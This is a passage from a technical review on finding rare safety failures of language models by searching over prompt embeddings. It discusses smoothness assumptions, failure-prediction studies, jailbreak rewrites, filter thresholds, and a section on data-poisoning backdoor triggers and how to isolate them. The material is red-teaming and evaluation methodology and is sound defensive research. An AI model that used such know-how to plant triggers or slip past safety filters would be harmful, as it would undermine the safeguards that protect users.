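| B | 0.1 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.0126 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.0047 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| E | 0.7 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
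| F | 0.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

Four pairs are 0.1 apart: A–B, B–C, D–E and E–F. Their squared differences are 0.01, 0.09, 0 and 0.0025, which average 0.0256. Subtracting the average noise of 0.0114 leaves V = 0.0142. Its square root is 0.12, so prompts 0.1 apart typically differ by about 12 percentage points, a slope of 1.2. The nine pairs that combine one of A, B and C with one of D, E and F are between 0.4 and 0.8 apart. For these, V is 0.119 and the typical difference is 34 points.

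The average failure rate is 17.5%. When the model fails on one prompt, it has a 33% chance of failing on another prompt 0.1 away and a 3% chance of failing on a distant one. By either measure, failures cluster on the left of the line.

The slopes of the four close pairs are 1, 3, 0 and 0.5. A tester who took the typical slope of 1.2 as L would conclude from B's 40% failure rate that C must fail at least 28% of the time, but C failed in 10% of its responses. The slope of 3 between B and C is uncertain, however. The difference between their failure rates has a standard error of 0.13, so the slope ranges from 0.4 to 5.6 within two standard errors. With 200 responses to each prompt and the same failure rates, the range would be 2.2 to 3.8.

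The noise terms for D and E are zero because neither prompt produced a failure, but a prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of producing no failures in 20 responses. The correction can therefore be wrong for a single pair, although it is right on average.

### Why average smoothness does not bound the worst case

L is the largest slope between any two prompts, so a steep slope confirmed in a pilot is a lower limit on L. Gentle slopes, however many, don't give an upper limit, because a failure region can fit between the tested prompts.

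Rare failures make this much worse. In the earlier pool, 20 of 10,000 prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. Suppose the 20 are scattered, and every prompt's nearest neighbour is 0.1 away. Only about 0.4% of neighbouring pairs include a failing prompt, so V is 0.001 and the typical difference is about 3 percentage points. The typical slope is 0.3, the 95th and 99th percentiles of the slope are both zero, and the largest slope is 5. The pool looks very smooth by nearly every summary, even though no failing prompt has a neighbour that fails.

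Percentiles are more useful if the tester calculates them only for pairs with at least one failing prompt. In this pool, they would all be 5. But this requires a failing prompt in the pilot, and a random sample of 300 prompts misses all 20 failing prompts about 54% of the time, which makes the estimated slope zero everywhere.

*How Much Data Is Enough?* (Thompson, 2025) notes that a medical AI model's predicted probabilities can be accurate on average but badly wrong for rare conditions. The paper discusses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample's distribution can be from the true one. For 1,000 slopes from independent pairs, the inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that every measured percentile is within about 4.3 points of its true position, so the measured 95th percentile is between the true 91st and 99th. The inequality doesn't limit how steep the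 steepest 4% of pairs might be.

Thompson also shows how to extend a guarantee from a finite set of points to a whole space by covering the space with balls whose radius is proportional to 1/L. This method requires knowing L in advance, so it can't be used to estimate L.

The zooming algorithm can tolerate steep slopes between mediocre prompts because its proof compares prompts only with the best one, which here is the prompt that produces the worst failure. But a pilot is least likely to have measured the slopes around that prompt, and they may be very steep. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that when models answered maths problems built from templates, a few particular names or numbers accounted for a large share of the failures. Yet swapping one name for another may barely move an embedding.

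Average smoothness is still useful for ranking untested prompts by their neighbours' results. This ranking only requires that the neighbours of failing prompts fail more often than other prompts do.

### Predicting hidden failures on AIRBench

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) provides the best direct test of whether failure is smooth over an embedding. It used all 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark organised by the kinds of risk that laws and company policies cover. The target models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, ran at a temperature of 0.2. Each gave five responses per prompt, then 150 new responses per prompt in a separate run.

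| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 responses per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate, 150 responses per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in the first 5 | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in the later 150 | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with a failure only in the later 150 | 790 | 214 |

Five responses were enough to estimate the average failure rate, but they missed about half of Qwen's failing prompts and more than two thirds of Gemma's. Broadwater and Broadwater call the prompts in the last row hidden failures. These made up 16.0% of the 4,923 prompts with no early failure for Qwen and 3.8% of the 5,610 for Gemma.

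The researchers then tried to predict which prompts these were, using only the first five responses and nothing from the later run. Their main predictor was a set of boosted decision trees that took 1,024 embedding coordinates and 35 simple text features, such as length and readability. They divided the prompts into five parts and predicted each part after training on the other four. They kept prompts with the same intent in the same part, so the predictor couldn't succeed just by matching a prompt to a reworded version in its training data.

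The predictor ranked 493 prompts as the riskiest tenth for Qwen, and 201 of them (40.8%) were hidden failures, compared with 16.0% for random selection. The ratio of these two rates, called the lift, is 2.54 (95% confidence interval 2.30 to 2.81). For Gemma, 40 of 561 were hidden failures, a lift of 1.87 (1.34 to 2.36). A perfect ranking would have achieved a lift of 6.2 for Qwen and 10 for Gemma.

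Simpler rankings test smoothness more directly. The nearest-neighbour rule scores a prompt by how many of the 20 closest training prompts had at least one failure among their first five responses.

| Ranking | Lift for Qwen | Lift for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, embedding and text features | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Boosted trees, embedding only | 2.44 | 1.73 |
| Boosted trees, text features only | 2.48 | 1.12 |
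| 20 nearest neighbours | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Average similarity to the five closest failing prompts | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Logistic regression, embedding and text features | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |

Most of the lift comes from distance alone. This is good evidence that failing prompts are near other failing prompts, even when their intents differ. A real search could also use neighbours with the same intent, so it might do better.

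The table also shows that, for Qwen, the 35 text features did about as well as the embedding, so part of the neighbours' success may come from shared wording or style. For Gemma, simply choosing the longest prompts found 35 hidden failures, compared with 39 for the nearest-neighbour rule. Broadwater and Broadwater did not test whether such differences were statistically significant.

Logistic regression is close to the single-index model described earlier, because it predicts failure from a prompt's position along one direction. Its lower lift suggests that one direction doesn't capture Qwen's failures well, though it may instead have overfitted with more than 1,000 features.

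The study doesn't estimate L. It counted a prompt as a hidden failure whether the prompt failed once or 40 times in 150 responses, so the results show which prompts are more likely to fail at all, but not how much their failure probabilities differ.

### How far to trust the labels

The judge was GPT-4o-mini. To check it, one of the researchers scored 200 responses without seeing its labels. The two agreed on 80.0%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.598, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researcher agreed with 81.1% of the judge's failure labels, and the judge caught 76.0% of the failures that the researcher found.

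These errors could matter a lot, since a single failure label in 150 is enough to make a prompt a hidden failure. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe responses to a prompt, that prompt would have a 53% chance of counting as a hidden failure even if the model never misbehaved. We can't tell from the human check how common such errors were, because its sample wasn't typical. The judge had flagged about 90 of the 200 responses, far above the rates in the main experiment. The same judge also labelled both runs, so if it tends to make mistakes on particular topics, a predictor can achieve lift by learning where the judge errs.

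However, most early failures recurred. Of the 771 prompts that failed in Qwen's first five responses, 764 failed again in the separate run, as did 76 of Gemma's 84. This suggests the judge was mostly detecting a stable property of the prompt, whatever that property was.

A smaller test on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, adds little. It used 313 prompts with Qwen, and 20 further responses after the first five. When the model had a basic safety instruction, the riskiest tenth of prompts contained one of two hidden failures, a lift of 4.98. Without that instruction, the riskiest tenth contained three of 21, a lift of 1.41. Under StrongREJECT's own scoring rules, the lifts were 2.46 with the instruction (two of eight) and 1.25 without it (two of 16). All four confidence intervals included no benefit.

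### What a lift of 2.5 saves

A lift of 2.5 means that finding each failure takes 1/2.5 as many responses, or 60% fewer. For Qwen, testing the top 493 prompts 150 times each takes about 74,000 responses and finds 201 hidden failures. Random selection would need about 1,250 prompts and 188,000 responses to find as many. Both approaches also need the initial five responses to all 5,694 prompts, which adds another 28,000. Including these, testing the top prompts takes about 53% fewer responses than random selection.

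This is a worthwhile saving on a large evaluation, but a tester who stops after the top tenth will miss three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures.

For very rare failures, the same lift may not be enough. Suppose one random query in 10,000 produces a failure. A lift of 2.5 raises this to one in 4,000, and the chance of finding at least one failure in 1,000 queries rises from about 10% to 22%. Even that improvement assumes the predictor has earlier failures to learn from, because the nearest-neighbour rule can't rank queries until it has seen one. In the AIRBench study, it had hundreds for Qwen and dozens for Gemma.

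### Maps of failure regions

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) studied the shape of failure regions directly in *Manifold of Failure*. They mapped prompts by how indirectly each one makes its request and how much authority its writer seems to have. A language model scored both from 0 to 1. They divided the map into 625 cells and used a search method called MAP-Elites to fill them. MAP-Elites repeatedly rewrites stored prompts and keeps a new one if it gets a more harmful response than the prompt already in its cell. Two judge models scored the harm from 0 to 1, and each target model received 15,000 queries.

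Of the three target models, Llama-3-8B had one broad failure region, with scores above 0.5 in 370 of the 394 cells that the search filled. GPT-OSS-20B had high scores in 146 of 227 filled cells, but these were mixed in with safe cells, and a small move across the map could lead from one kind to the other. For GPT-5-Mini, the search filled 72% of the map and no cell scored above 0.5.

Failure seems from these maps to be smooth for some models and rough for others, but each cell contains only the worst prompt found there. The worst of many attempts can look smooth even when individual prompts are not. On Llama-3-8B, the search made an average of 38 queries per filled cell. If every query had a 7% chance of a high score, regardless of where it was on the map, about 94% of the cells would contain a high-scoring prompt, which is the share Munshi and colleagues found. The real chances may have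 been much higher, but we can't tell from the map alone whether nearly every prompt in a region fails or only a few do.

The axes also differ from an embedding, because two equally indirect and equally authoritative prompts can share a cell even if they ask for different things. The study therefore doesn't measure how p(x) varies over sentence embeddings, and a zooming search over embeddings couldn't rely on these regions.

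GPT-5-Mini's ceiling of exactly 0.50 may be partly due to the scoring method. The judges' safe-or-unsafe votes appear to make up half the score, so a model could never score above 0.50 if both judges always called its responses safe.

The broad region in Llama-3-8B has sharp edges. Munshi and colleagues estimate a Lipschitz constant of 6.75 for this model. On axes that run from 0 to 1, a constant this large would allow the score to go from completely safe to completely harmful over a distance of 0.15, or about four cells. They also found narrow bands, at particular levels of authority, where the score changed abruptly.

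### Distances based on how other models fail

If prompts with similar meanings don't fail together, a tester could define similarity by the failures themselves. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) represents each task by a behavioural embedding, a list of 18 numbers recording whether each of 18 language models passed or failed it. Two tasks are close if the same models fail on both, whatever the tasks are about.

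Saban compared these behavioural embeddings with ordinary semantic embeddings by clustering 1,253 maths, knowledge, coding and instruction-following tasks. Semantic embeddings alone left 45% of tasks unclustered, and 40% of the clusters included tasks from more than one benchmark. With behavioural embeddings alone, those figures were 20% and 81%. With a mixture that had a small semantic component, they were 3% and 87%. Some of the mixture's clusters grouped general-knowledge questions with programming problems, which a semantic encoder would place far apart.

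This comparison favours behavioural embeddings, because clustering tasks by which models fail them produces clusters with consistent failures. A fairer test is whether the clusters predict the failures of a model that wasn't used to form them. Saban left out one model at a time, built the clusters from the rest, and predicted the clusters in which the missing model would fail at least half the tasks. Copying the results of the most similar other model gave an AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A majority vote of the other models gave 0.74. Saban did not run the same test with semantic clusters, so it isn't clear how much the behavioural distance contributed to these results.

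Behavioural embeddings also take many model responses to create. With 10,000 prompts and 17 other models, collecting one response per model to each prompt means 170,000 responses before the search begins. That could be reasonable for a pool that a tester reuses on every new model, especially if the other models take little compute to run. Behavioural embeddings work less well for a search that writes new prompts as it goes, since every other model would have to answer each new prompt before it had a position in the embedding. A tester can't use the embeddings from Huang and colleagues to choose the next prompt, because they include the target's error, which is unknown until the target has answered.

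Saban's tasks were also tests of ability, often with low pass rates, which leaves open whether rare safety failures recur across models in the same way.

### Smoothness inside the models

Two other results concern different quantities, though they can look like evidence that language models are smooth. In *Entropy-informed Decoding*, Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026) made small random changes to the numerical inputs that represent a prompt inside a model. They compared the change in next-token probabilities with the change in the log-likelihood of a fixed continuation. Across 100 maths, coding and science prompts, a line fitted to the results had a slope of about 0.04.

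That comparison relates one output of the model to another, but a tester needs to know how the probability of failure changes with the distance between prompts. A small random change to the inputs also usually doesn't correspond to any real text, whereas replacing one word with another moves them further and in a specific direction. Even in this comparison, the average is a poor guide to the extremes, since the 95th percentile of the slopes was about 1.5, nearly 40 times the fitted slope.

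Thompson proves smoothness, but for a different kind of model. CLIP-style classifiers label an image by comparing its embedding with the embedding of a text prompt for each class. The score for a class is α times the dot product of the two embeddings, where α is a fixed scaling factor, and a smooth function converts the scores into probabilities. Moving the prompt embedding changes the score by at most α times the distance moved, so the resulting probability is Lipschitz in the prompt embedding.

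The proof works because the prompt influences the classifier only through its embedding. A chat model reads the prompt itself, while the embedding in a red-teaming search comes from a separate encoder. Two prompts could have nearly identical embeddings and still differ in a word that changes the chat model's response, so no similar proof is available.

Even where the proof applies, L can be too large to be useful. With two classes, moving one of the text embeddings can change the probability by as much as α/4 per unit of distance. If α is 100, L could be 25, and from a prompt that always produced one label we could infer nothing about another prompt more than 0.04 away.

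## Where nearby prompts fail at very different rates

Suppose a pilot study finds two prompts 0.02 apart, one that makes the model fail 90% of the time and one that never does. The slope between them is 0.9/0.02 = 45, so the Lipschitz constant L must be at least 45. With L = 45, a failure region with a peak failure probability of 0.9 may have a radius of only 0.02.

One such pair raises the number of queries needed for the whole search. If L were 9, a region of this height would have a radius of at least 0.1. An even chance of hitting one hidden region in the five-dimensional cube used earlier takes at least 1,700 queries when L is 9 and 5.4 million when L is 45.

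The zooming algorithm also gains almost nothing from distances at this value of L. Any two prompts more than 0.022 apart count as unrelated, and prompts in most pools are much farther apart than that. With a budget of 10,000 queries and no failures, the algorithm would send each prompt 18 times before activating another, and would reach only about 555 prompts. If the tester wrongly assumed that L was 1, the algorithm could miss the failing prompt, because once the safe prompt was active, its confidence ball would cover the failing one until the algorithm had sent the safe prompt about 46,000 times.

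### Continuous networks and steep functions

Nearby prompts can fail at very different rates even though a language model's next-token probabilities change continuously with the vectors that represent its input tokens. Continuity doesn't limit how fast those probabilities change, and the tester measures distance between sentence embeddings, not between token vectors.

The slope can be very large. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, self-attention layers update each token's vector using an average of the vectors in the sequence, weighted according to dot products between them. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the standard form of this operation has no Lipschitz constant if the vectors can be arbitrarily large.

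Their proof uses a token whose vector is zero. All its dot products are zero, so every token gets equal weight. Moving the vector slightly away from zero shifts the weights, which changes the output more when the other vectors are far apart. In a one-dimensional example, three tokens have values 0, 10 and −10, and the weights are proportional to e raised to the product of two values. The output for the first token is the plain average, 0. Changing its value from 0 to 0.1 moves the output to about 5.8. The slope at zero is 67, and it would be about 6,700 if the other values were 100 and −100.

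In real models, normalisation layers limit the size of the vectors, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that the set of possible inputs is finite. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes self-attention as Lipschitz near any given input, with a bound that grows with the input's size and length. So a finite constant exists, but its size is disputed.

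Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that, for bounded inputs, the Lipschitz constant of one self-attention layer grows at most as √n, where n is the number of tokens. On real text in the older models BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth of about n^(1/4). Making a prompt 16 times as long would therefore quadruple the theoretical bound and roughly double the measured value.

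Stacking layers has a larger effect. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax, the function that turns dot products into weights, has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2, and reports measured values of up to 0.4995 in Qwen3. The steepness comes from the matrix multiplications around softmax and from repeated layers. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses the rule that a layer which adds its result to its own input has a constant of at most 1 + L, where L is the constant of the added part. If L = 1, the combined bound for 64 such layers is 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19.

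In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the Lipschitz bound small during training. Their 145-million-parameter transformer reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text with a bound below 10, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the bound to 10^264. This bound combines the worst case of every layer, and the activations they recorded were nowhere near the worst case. Real models may be far smoother than the bound suggests, but a tester can't get a usable value of L from it.

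Even a small Lipschitz constant for the network wouldn't guarantee a small L over sentence embeddings. Suppose the failure probability changed by at most 0.9 per unit of distance between token vectors. Replacing one word might move the token vectors by 1 unit and the sentence embedding by 0.02. The failure probability could then change by 0.9 over an embedding distance of 0.02, which would again make L at least 45. Smoothness would carry over from token vectors to sentence embeddings only if prompts with similar embeddings also had similar token vectors. But developers train encoders to place differently worded sentences close together when they mean the same thing.

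### Differences that the encoder misses

If two requests differ only by the word "not", one digit or a misspelling, an encoder may give them almost the same embedding because they share a topic and most of their words. This can happen even if the difference determines whether the target model refuses.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) tested whether prompts with similar embeddings produce similar behavior. Five language models received instructions for judging text, with five wordings of each instruction that human annotators rated as close to equivalent. The cosine similarity between the wordings' embeddings was 0.92 to 0.95. Agreement between verdicts from different wordings, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.0 to 0.7, compared with 0.86 when the same wording was repeated. The correlation between similarity and agreement was −0.11, which was not statistically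 significant.

The similarities covered such a narrow range that a strong correlation was unlikely. These prompts were also further apart than a cosine similarity of 0.93 suggests. For embeddings of length 1, that is a straight-line distance of about 0.37, so even total disagreement would require an L of only about 2.7. The study shows that an encoder can miss differences that matter, but it isn't evidence of slopes as high as 45.

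Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, examined the target model's internals to see why it fails on some rewrites. They used 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and six rewrites of each. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly but got 193 of their 2,394 rewrites wrong (8.1%). For 92 questions, it got some rewrites wrong and others right.

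Some rewrites may have changed the question's meaning, since an AI screener rejected more than half of the 600 it checked. But among the screened rewrites of questions that Qwen had answered correctly, the failure rate was 8.6% for those that passed and 7.4% for those that didn't, so changes in meaning don't seem to explain the failures.

Three measurements together predicted which rewrites would fail, with an AUC of 0.953: the correct answer's lead over its closest rival on the original question, the size of the change the rewrite caused inside the model, and how much that change grew between two late layers. The lead alone gave an AUC of 0.869, so prompts that the model handles correctly by a narrow margin are the most likely to have failing neighbours.

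The direction of the internal change mattered as well as its size. Hu and colleagues took pairs of rewrites of the same question, one failing and one passing, and swapped the directions of their internal changes while keeping the sizes fixed. This corrected 33 of 44 failing rewrites (75%) and made 34% of the passing ones fail, compared with about 39% and about 1% for random directions. A distance measures how far apart two prompts are but not in which direction, so even one based on the target's own activations would omit information that affects failure.

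A further test on ReClor, a set of reading and logic questions, provides the clearest evidence of steepness. Each of 538 rewrites appeared with its answer options in four orders, making 2,152 versions. The analysis included only questions that Qwen answered correctly in all four orders before rewriting. Qwen failed on 37 versions, which came from 32 rewrites. It failed on 28 of those rewrites in just one order and on none of them in all four.

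These counts imply that a rewrite that fails in one order has about an 11% chance of failing in another, compared with an overall rate of 1.7%. Failures cluster strongly, yet about nine out of ten of these very close neighbours are safe. A search that ranks prompts by nearby failures can use this sixfold increase, but a Lipschitz search with a small L would wrongly predict that nearly all the neighbours fail. The study didn't measure sentence embeddings, but reordering the options leaves every sentence intact, so most encoders would probably place the versions close together.

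An encoder blind spot appears in a search log as a failing prompt whose closest neighbours stay safe even after many samples, and a reader can identify a small difference in text between them. The tester can embed the same prompts with a second encoder. If the second encoder separates the failing prompts from the safe ones, the first encoder is the problem, and switching may fix it.

### Formatting, and errors made by the scorer

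Much of the early evidence that small prompt changes can sharply change a model's performance came from formatting. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options without changing the task. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a single task differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. On another task, removing the colons after two field names raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

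They also tested smoothness directly by making two small edits to a format, one after the other, and checking whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. If accuracy varied smoothly, this should happen often. It happened in 32.4% of cases for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others, close to the 33.3% expected if the results were randomly ordered. Sampling noise may explain part of this result, because each accuracy estimate used only 250 examples and most single edits changed it by less than five points.

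The same study used bandits to find the best and worst of 320 formats, treating the formats as unrelated arms. With 51,200 evaluations, Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, estimated the gap between best and worst to within 1 point of the true value. Dividing the evaluations equally among the formats came within 4 points, and the study's UCB rule did worse than that, coming within 11.

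Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from scoring. Many benchmarks look for an exact answer string or compare the probabilities of the listed options, so they can mark a correct answer wrong when the model phrases it differently. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers both with these standard methods and with a language model as judge. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 0.28 with standard scoring and 0.005 with the judge.

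Average accuracy can stay stable across prompt templates while results on individual questions change. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 ARC-Challenge questions and found that the model got 14% of the questions right under some templates and wrong under others. Across samples from all six benchmarks, the figure was 27%. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, so the average barely moved. A stable average may be enough for comparing models, but it doesn't help a red-teaming search find the individual prompts that fail.

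More recent work finds both real sensitivity to prompt changes and apparent sensitivity caused by scoring errors. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, moved the task instruction away from the text that five small models had to classify. Accuracy fell by 6 to 47 points for every model on both single-sentence tasks, but barely changed on two reasoning benchmarks. In another test, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, their scorer looked for the answer in the wrong place. This caused most of the apparent drop in accuracy on ARC-Challenge, from between 71% and 90% to between 10% and 20%.

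Some systems are much less sensitive to rewording. *KairosAgent* (2026) describes a forecasting agent whose accuracy changed by at most 1.95 points when its developers reworded its instructions for using tools. The size of the effect depends on the model, the task and the kind of edit.

Most of this research measures ability, not safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats this work as a reason to test whether formatting affects safety results, not as proof that it does. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, provide direct evidence about wording. They rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles and tested 17 model configurations. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those in the most vulnerable of the 20 styles. Some styles encoded the text, so many of the rewritten prompts may have been far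 from the originals in embedding space.

To detect a scoring error, the tester can read the responses on both sides of a jump. If two responses are nearly the same but have different labels, the jump comes from the scorer. Using a language model as the judge helps but doesn't remove the problem, because Subasic and colleagues found that rewording the judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. The tester should therefore rescore important failures with several other wordings of those instructions.

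### Triggers planted in the training data

A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular string, called a trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding training documents that pair the trigger with the behavior.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents it takes to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. About 250 documents were enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training tokens.

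If only the exact trigger works, failing prompts are spread across the whole embedding space, because a prompt on any topic can fail once it contains the trigger. Each failing prompt is close to a safe one, which is the same prompt without the trigger. Strings that almost match the trigger have no effect, so they can't guide the search. A three-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of about 1.25 × 10^14 possibilities, so neither random prompts nor a Lipschitz search has a realistic chance of finding it.

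Mixing in clean data might not weaken a backdoor and could even strengthen it. Clean examples that closely resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger could teach the model when not to misbehave. That would sharpen the boundary between safe and failing prompts and make ordinary prompts look safer in tests.

If a search hits a trigger by luck, the log will contain a failing prompt surrounded by safe prompts on the same topic. To find the string responsible, the tester can delete half of the prompt, keep whichever half still fails, and repeat. Six rounds reduce a 256-token prompt to four tokens, provided no cut splits the trigger. If adding those four tokens to prompts on other topics also causes failures, the cause is a trigger, and more searching near the original prompt would waste queries.

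### Greedy decoding and filters

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) always chooses the most likely next token, so it can turn a small difference in probabilities into a complete change of behavior. Suppose the first token of a response has only two options, one that leads the model to refuse and one that leads it to comply. At temperature 1, the chance of complying is 49% for one prompt and 51% for another 0.02 away. Sampling at temperature τ divides the difference between the two tokens' scores by τ, so lowering τ pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

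| Temperature | Failure probability, first prompt | Failure probability, second prompt | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 19 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 |

The same two prompts and the same model can therefore have a slope of 1 or 50, depending on a setting that the tester may control. Real responses involve many tokens, so the effect is less tidy, but greedy decoding can still produce a jump in the failure rate wherever two tokens are nearly tied. The multiple-choice tests by Hu and colleagues work the same way, because they count only the highest-scoring option, so each version of a question either fails or passes.

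Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which token greedy decoding picks when two are nearly tied, so one query per prompt may not be enough, even though greedy decoding in theory always gives the same response to the same prompt. Subasic and colleagues ran identical prompts five times at a temperature of almost zero and found that 89.8% of verdicts matched. Latif and colleagues ran two greedy evaluations of the same models with the same recorded settings and got different safety rankings. One retrained model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points above the original's in one run and 5.5 points below it in the other.

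If almost every prompt fails either always or never, and a jump in failure rate between nearby prompts disappears when the tester samples at a higher temperature, greedy decoding is the likely cause of the jump. The failure rate varies more smoothly at the higher temperature, so the tester can search there and then check the highest-failing prompts again at temperature 0. But if the deployed system uses greedy decoding, the jumps are real, and searching at a higher temperature may rank the prompts in the wrong order.

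Filters create jumps in failure probability at any temperature. Many systems run a separate classifier on the prompt and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a prompt that scores 0.49 reaches the model and one that scores 0.51 doesn't. The model might fail on the first prompt 90% of the time, while the second has a failure probability of zero. The failure probability jumps at the threshold even if the classifier's score is perfectly smooth over the embedding space.

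A filter usually returns the same fixed message or error code for every prompt it blocks, so this cause is easy to recognise. The tester should record blocks separately from refusals by the model. Otherwise, a group of blocked prompts looks like a safe region and the search moves away from it, even though the worst prompts that get through may be just outside it. Seeing the filter's score helps even more, because the tester can then model the filter and the target separately.

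### Conversations and agent tasks

In the examples so far, the prompt is the model's only input. In a long conversation or a multi-step agent task, later inputs also include the model's own earlier outputs, the user's replies and the results that tools return. The opening prompt still has a failure probability if the tester fixes how the user and tools behave, but that probability is an average over everything that might happen next.

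Small differences in failure rate between prompts can grow over many steps. If each step has an independent probability q of causing a failure, a task of n steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and two opening prompts 0.02 apart give q = 0 and q = 0.045. The whole task then fails 0% of the time with one prompt and 90% with the other, so the slope is 45, compared with 2.25 for a single step. When failures are rare, the slope for a task of n steps is up to n times the slope for one step.

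Real steps aren't independent, and errors can spread from one to the next. *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes "error snowballing" in mathematical reasoning, where one early mistake corrupts the steps that depend on it. An agent that misreads a file at the start of a task could fail similarly, although the paper's experiments don't cover agents. Two nearly identical opening prompts might then have very different outcomes because one makes the early mistake more likely.

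If failure depends mainly on something that occurs later, such as an unusual tool result, every opening prompt may instead have about the same failure probability. That probability then varies smoothly across opening prompts, but only because the choice of prompt hardly matters. Failures are rare on any one draw, and searching over opening prompts is no better than repeating one of them.

The tester can distinguish these cases by running each opening prompt several times. If outcomes vary as much between runs of the same prompt as between runs of different prompts, the opening prompt has little influence. The tester can then look for the last step that all the failing runs share, such as a particular tool error, and start new runs from just before it. If each prompt gives consistent results but close neighbours differ, the jump in failure rate comes from the opening prompt, and the tester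 can compare the neighbours' runs to find the step where they first diverge.

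## Searching when the smoothness constant is unknown or wrong

A pilot study gives a lower limit on L but no upper limit, so anyone who runs a zooming search has to guess a value. The search wastes queries if the guess is too high and can miss failures completely if it is too low. The tester can't tell from a log of safe responses whether the guess was too high or too low.

### What each mistake costs

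In the original embedding, each confidence ball has radius r(x)/L. If L is far too high, even the ball of an untried prompt contains no other prompt. The algorithm then activates a new prompt in every round and sends it once, because untried prompts always have the highest index. If the program picks uncovered prompts at random, this is random sampling without repeats. Capping rescaled distances at 1, as in the earlier examples, is worse, because each prompt then gets 18 queries before the next one becomes active.

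A low guess for L does more damage than a high one. Suppose the tester assumes that L is 1, but the pool contains a failure region with a peak of 0.8 and a true slope of 20, so the region's radius is 0.04. An active prompt at the edge of the region never fails. The worst prompt is 0.04 away and stays inactive until the active prompt's confidence radius falls below 0.04. With T = 10,000 and the standard confidence radius, this takes 18.42/0.04², or about 11,500 tries, which exceeds the budget. With L = 20, the rescaled distance would be 0.8 and 28 tries would be enough. A KL-based confidence radius (with c = 0) would cut the 11,500 tries to about 226, which is still a lot for one safe prompt.

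If these prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, a search with L = 1 tries only about six to eight of them in 10,000 queries, as long as every response is safe. Between a third and a half of the time, none of those prompts is in the failure region. A hundred random prompts would produce a failure 96% of the time.

A fixed grid performs better under the same wrong guess, at least in one dimension. Tuned to L = 1, it has 22 bins, and in at least one of them 35% or more of queries must produce failures, so a bandit would soon find it. In five dimensions, the grid has only four bins per side, and a bin containing the whole region would produce a failure about once in 2,200 queries.

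Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, describes the same theoretical asymmetry. Assuming too little smoothness weakens an algorithm's guarantee, but assuming too much may remove it entirely. In experiments on three one-dimensional functions, a fixed grid that assumed too much smoothness still did quite well. But none of those functions was flat with one narrow peak, which is the hard case for finding rare failures.

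### Estimating L before the search

The obvious remedy is to spend part of the budget on measuring L. Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu (2011), in *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant*, divide the space into m bins per side and send E random queries to each bin. They multiply the largest difference between the averages of diagonally adjacent bins by m, which gives a slope. They then add a margin for sampling error:

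margin = m × √((2/E) × ln(2m^d T))

The result determines how finely to divide the space for an ordinary bandit search with the remaining queries. For large enough T, the regret is of order L^(d/(d+2)) × T^((d+1)/(d+2)), the same as if L had been known.

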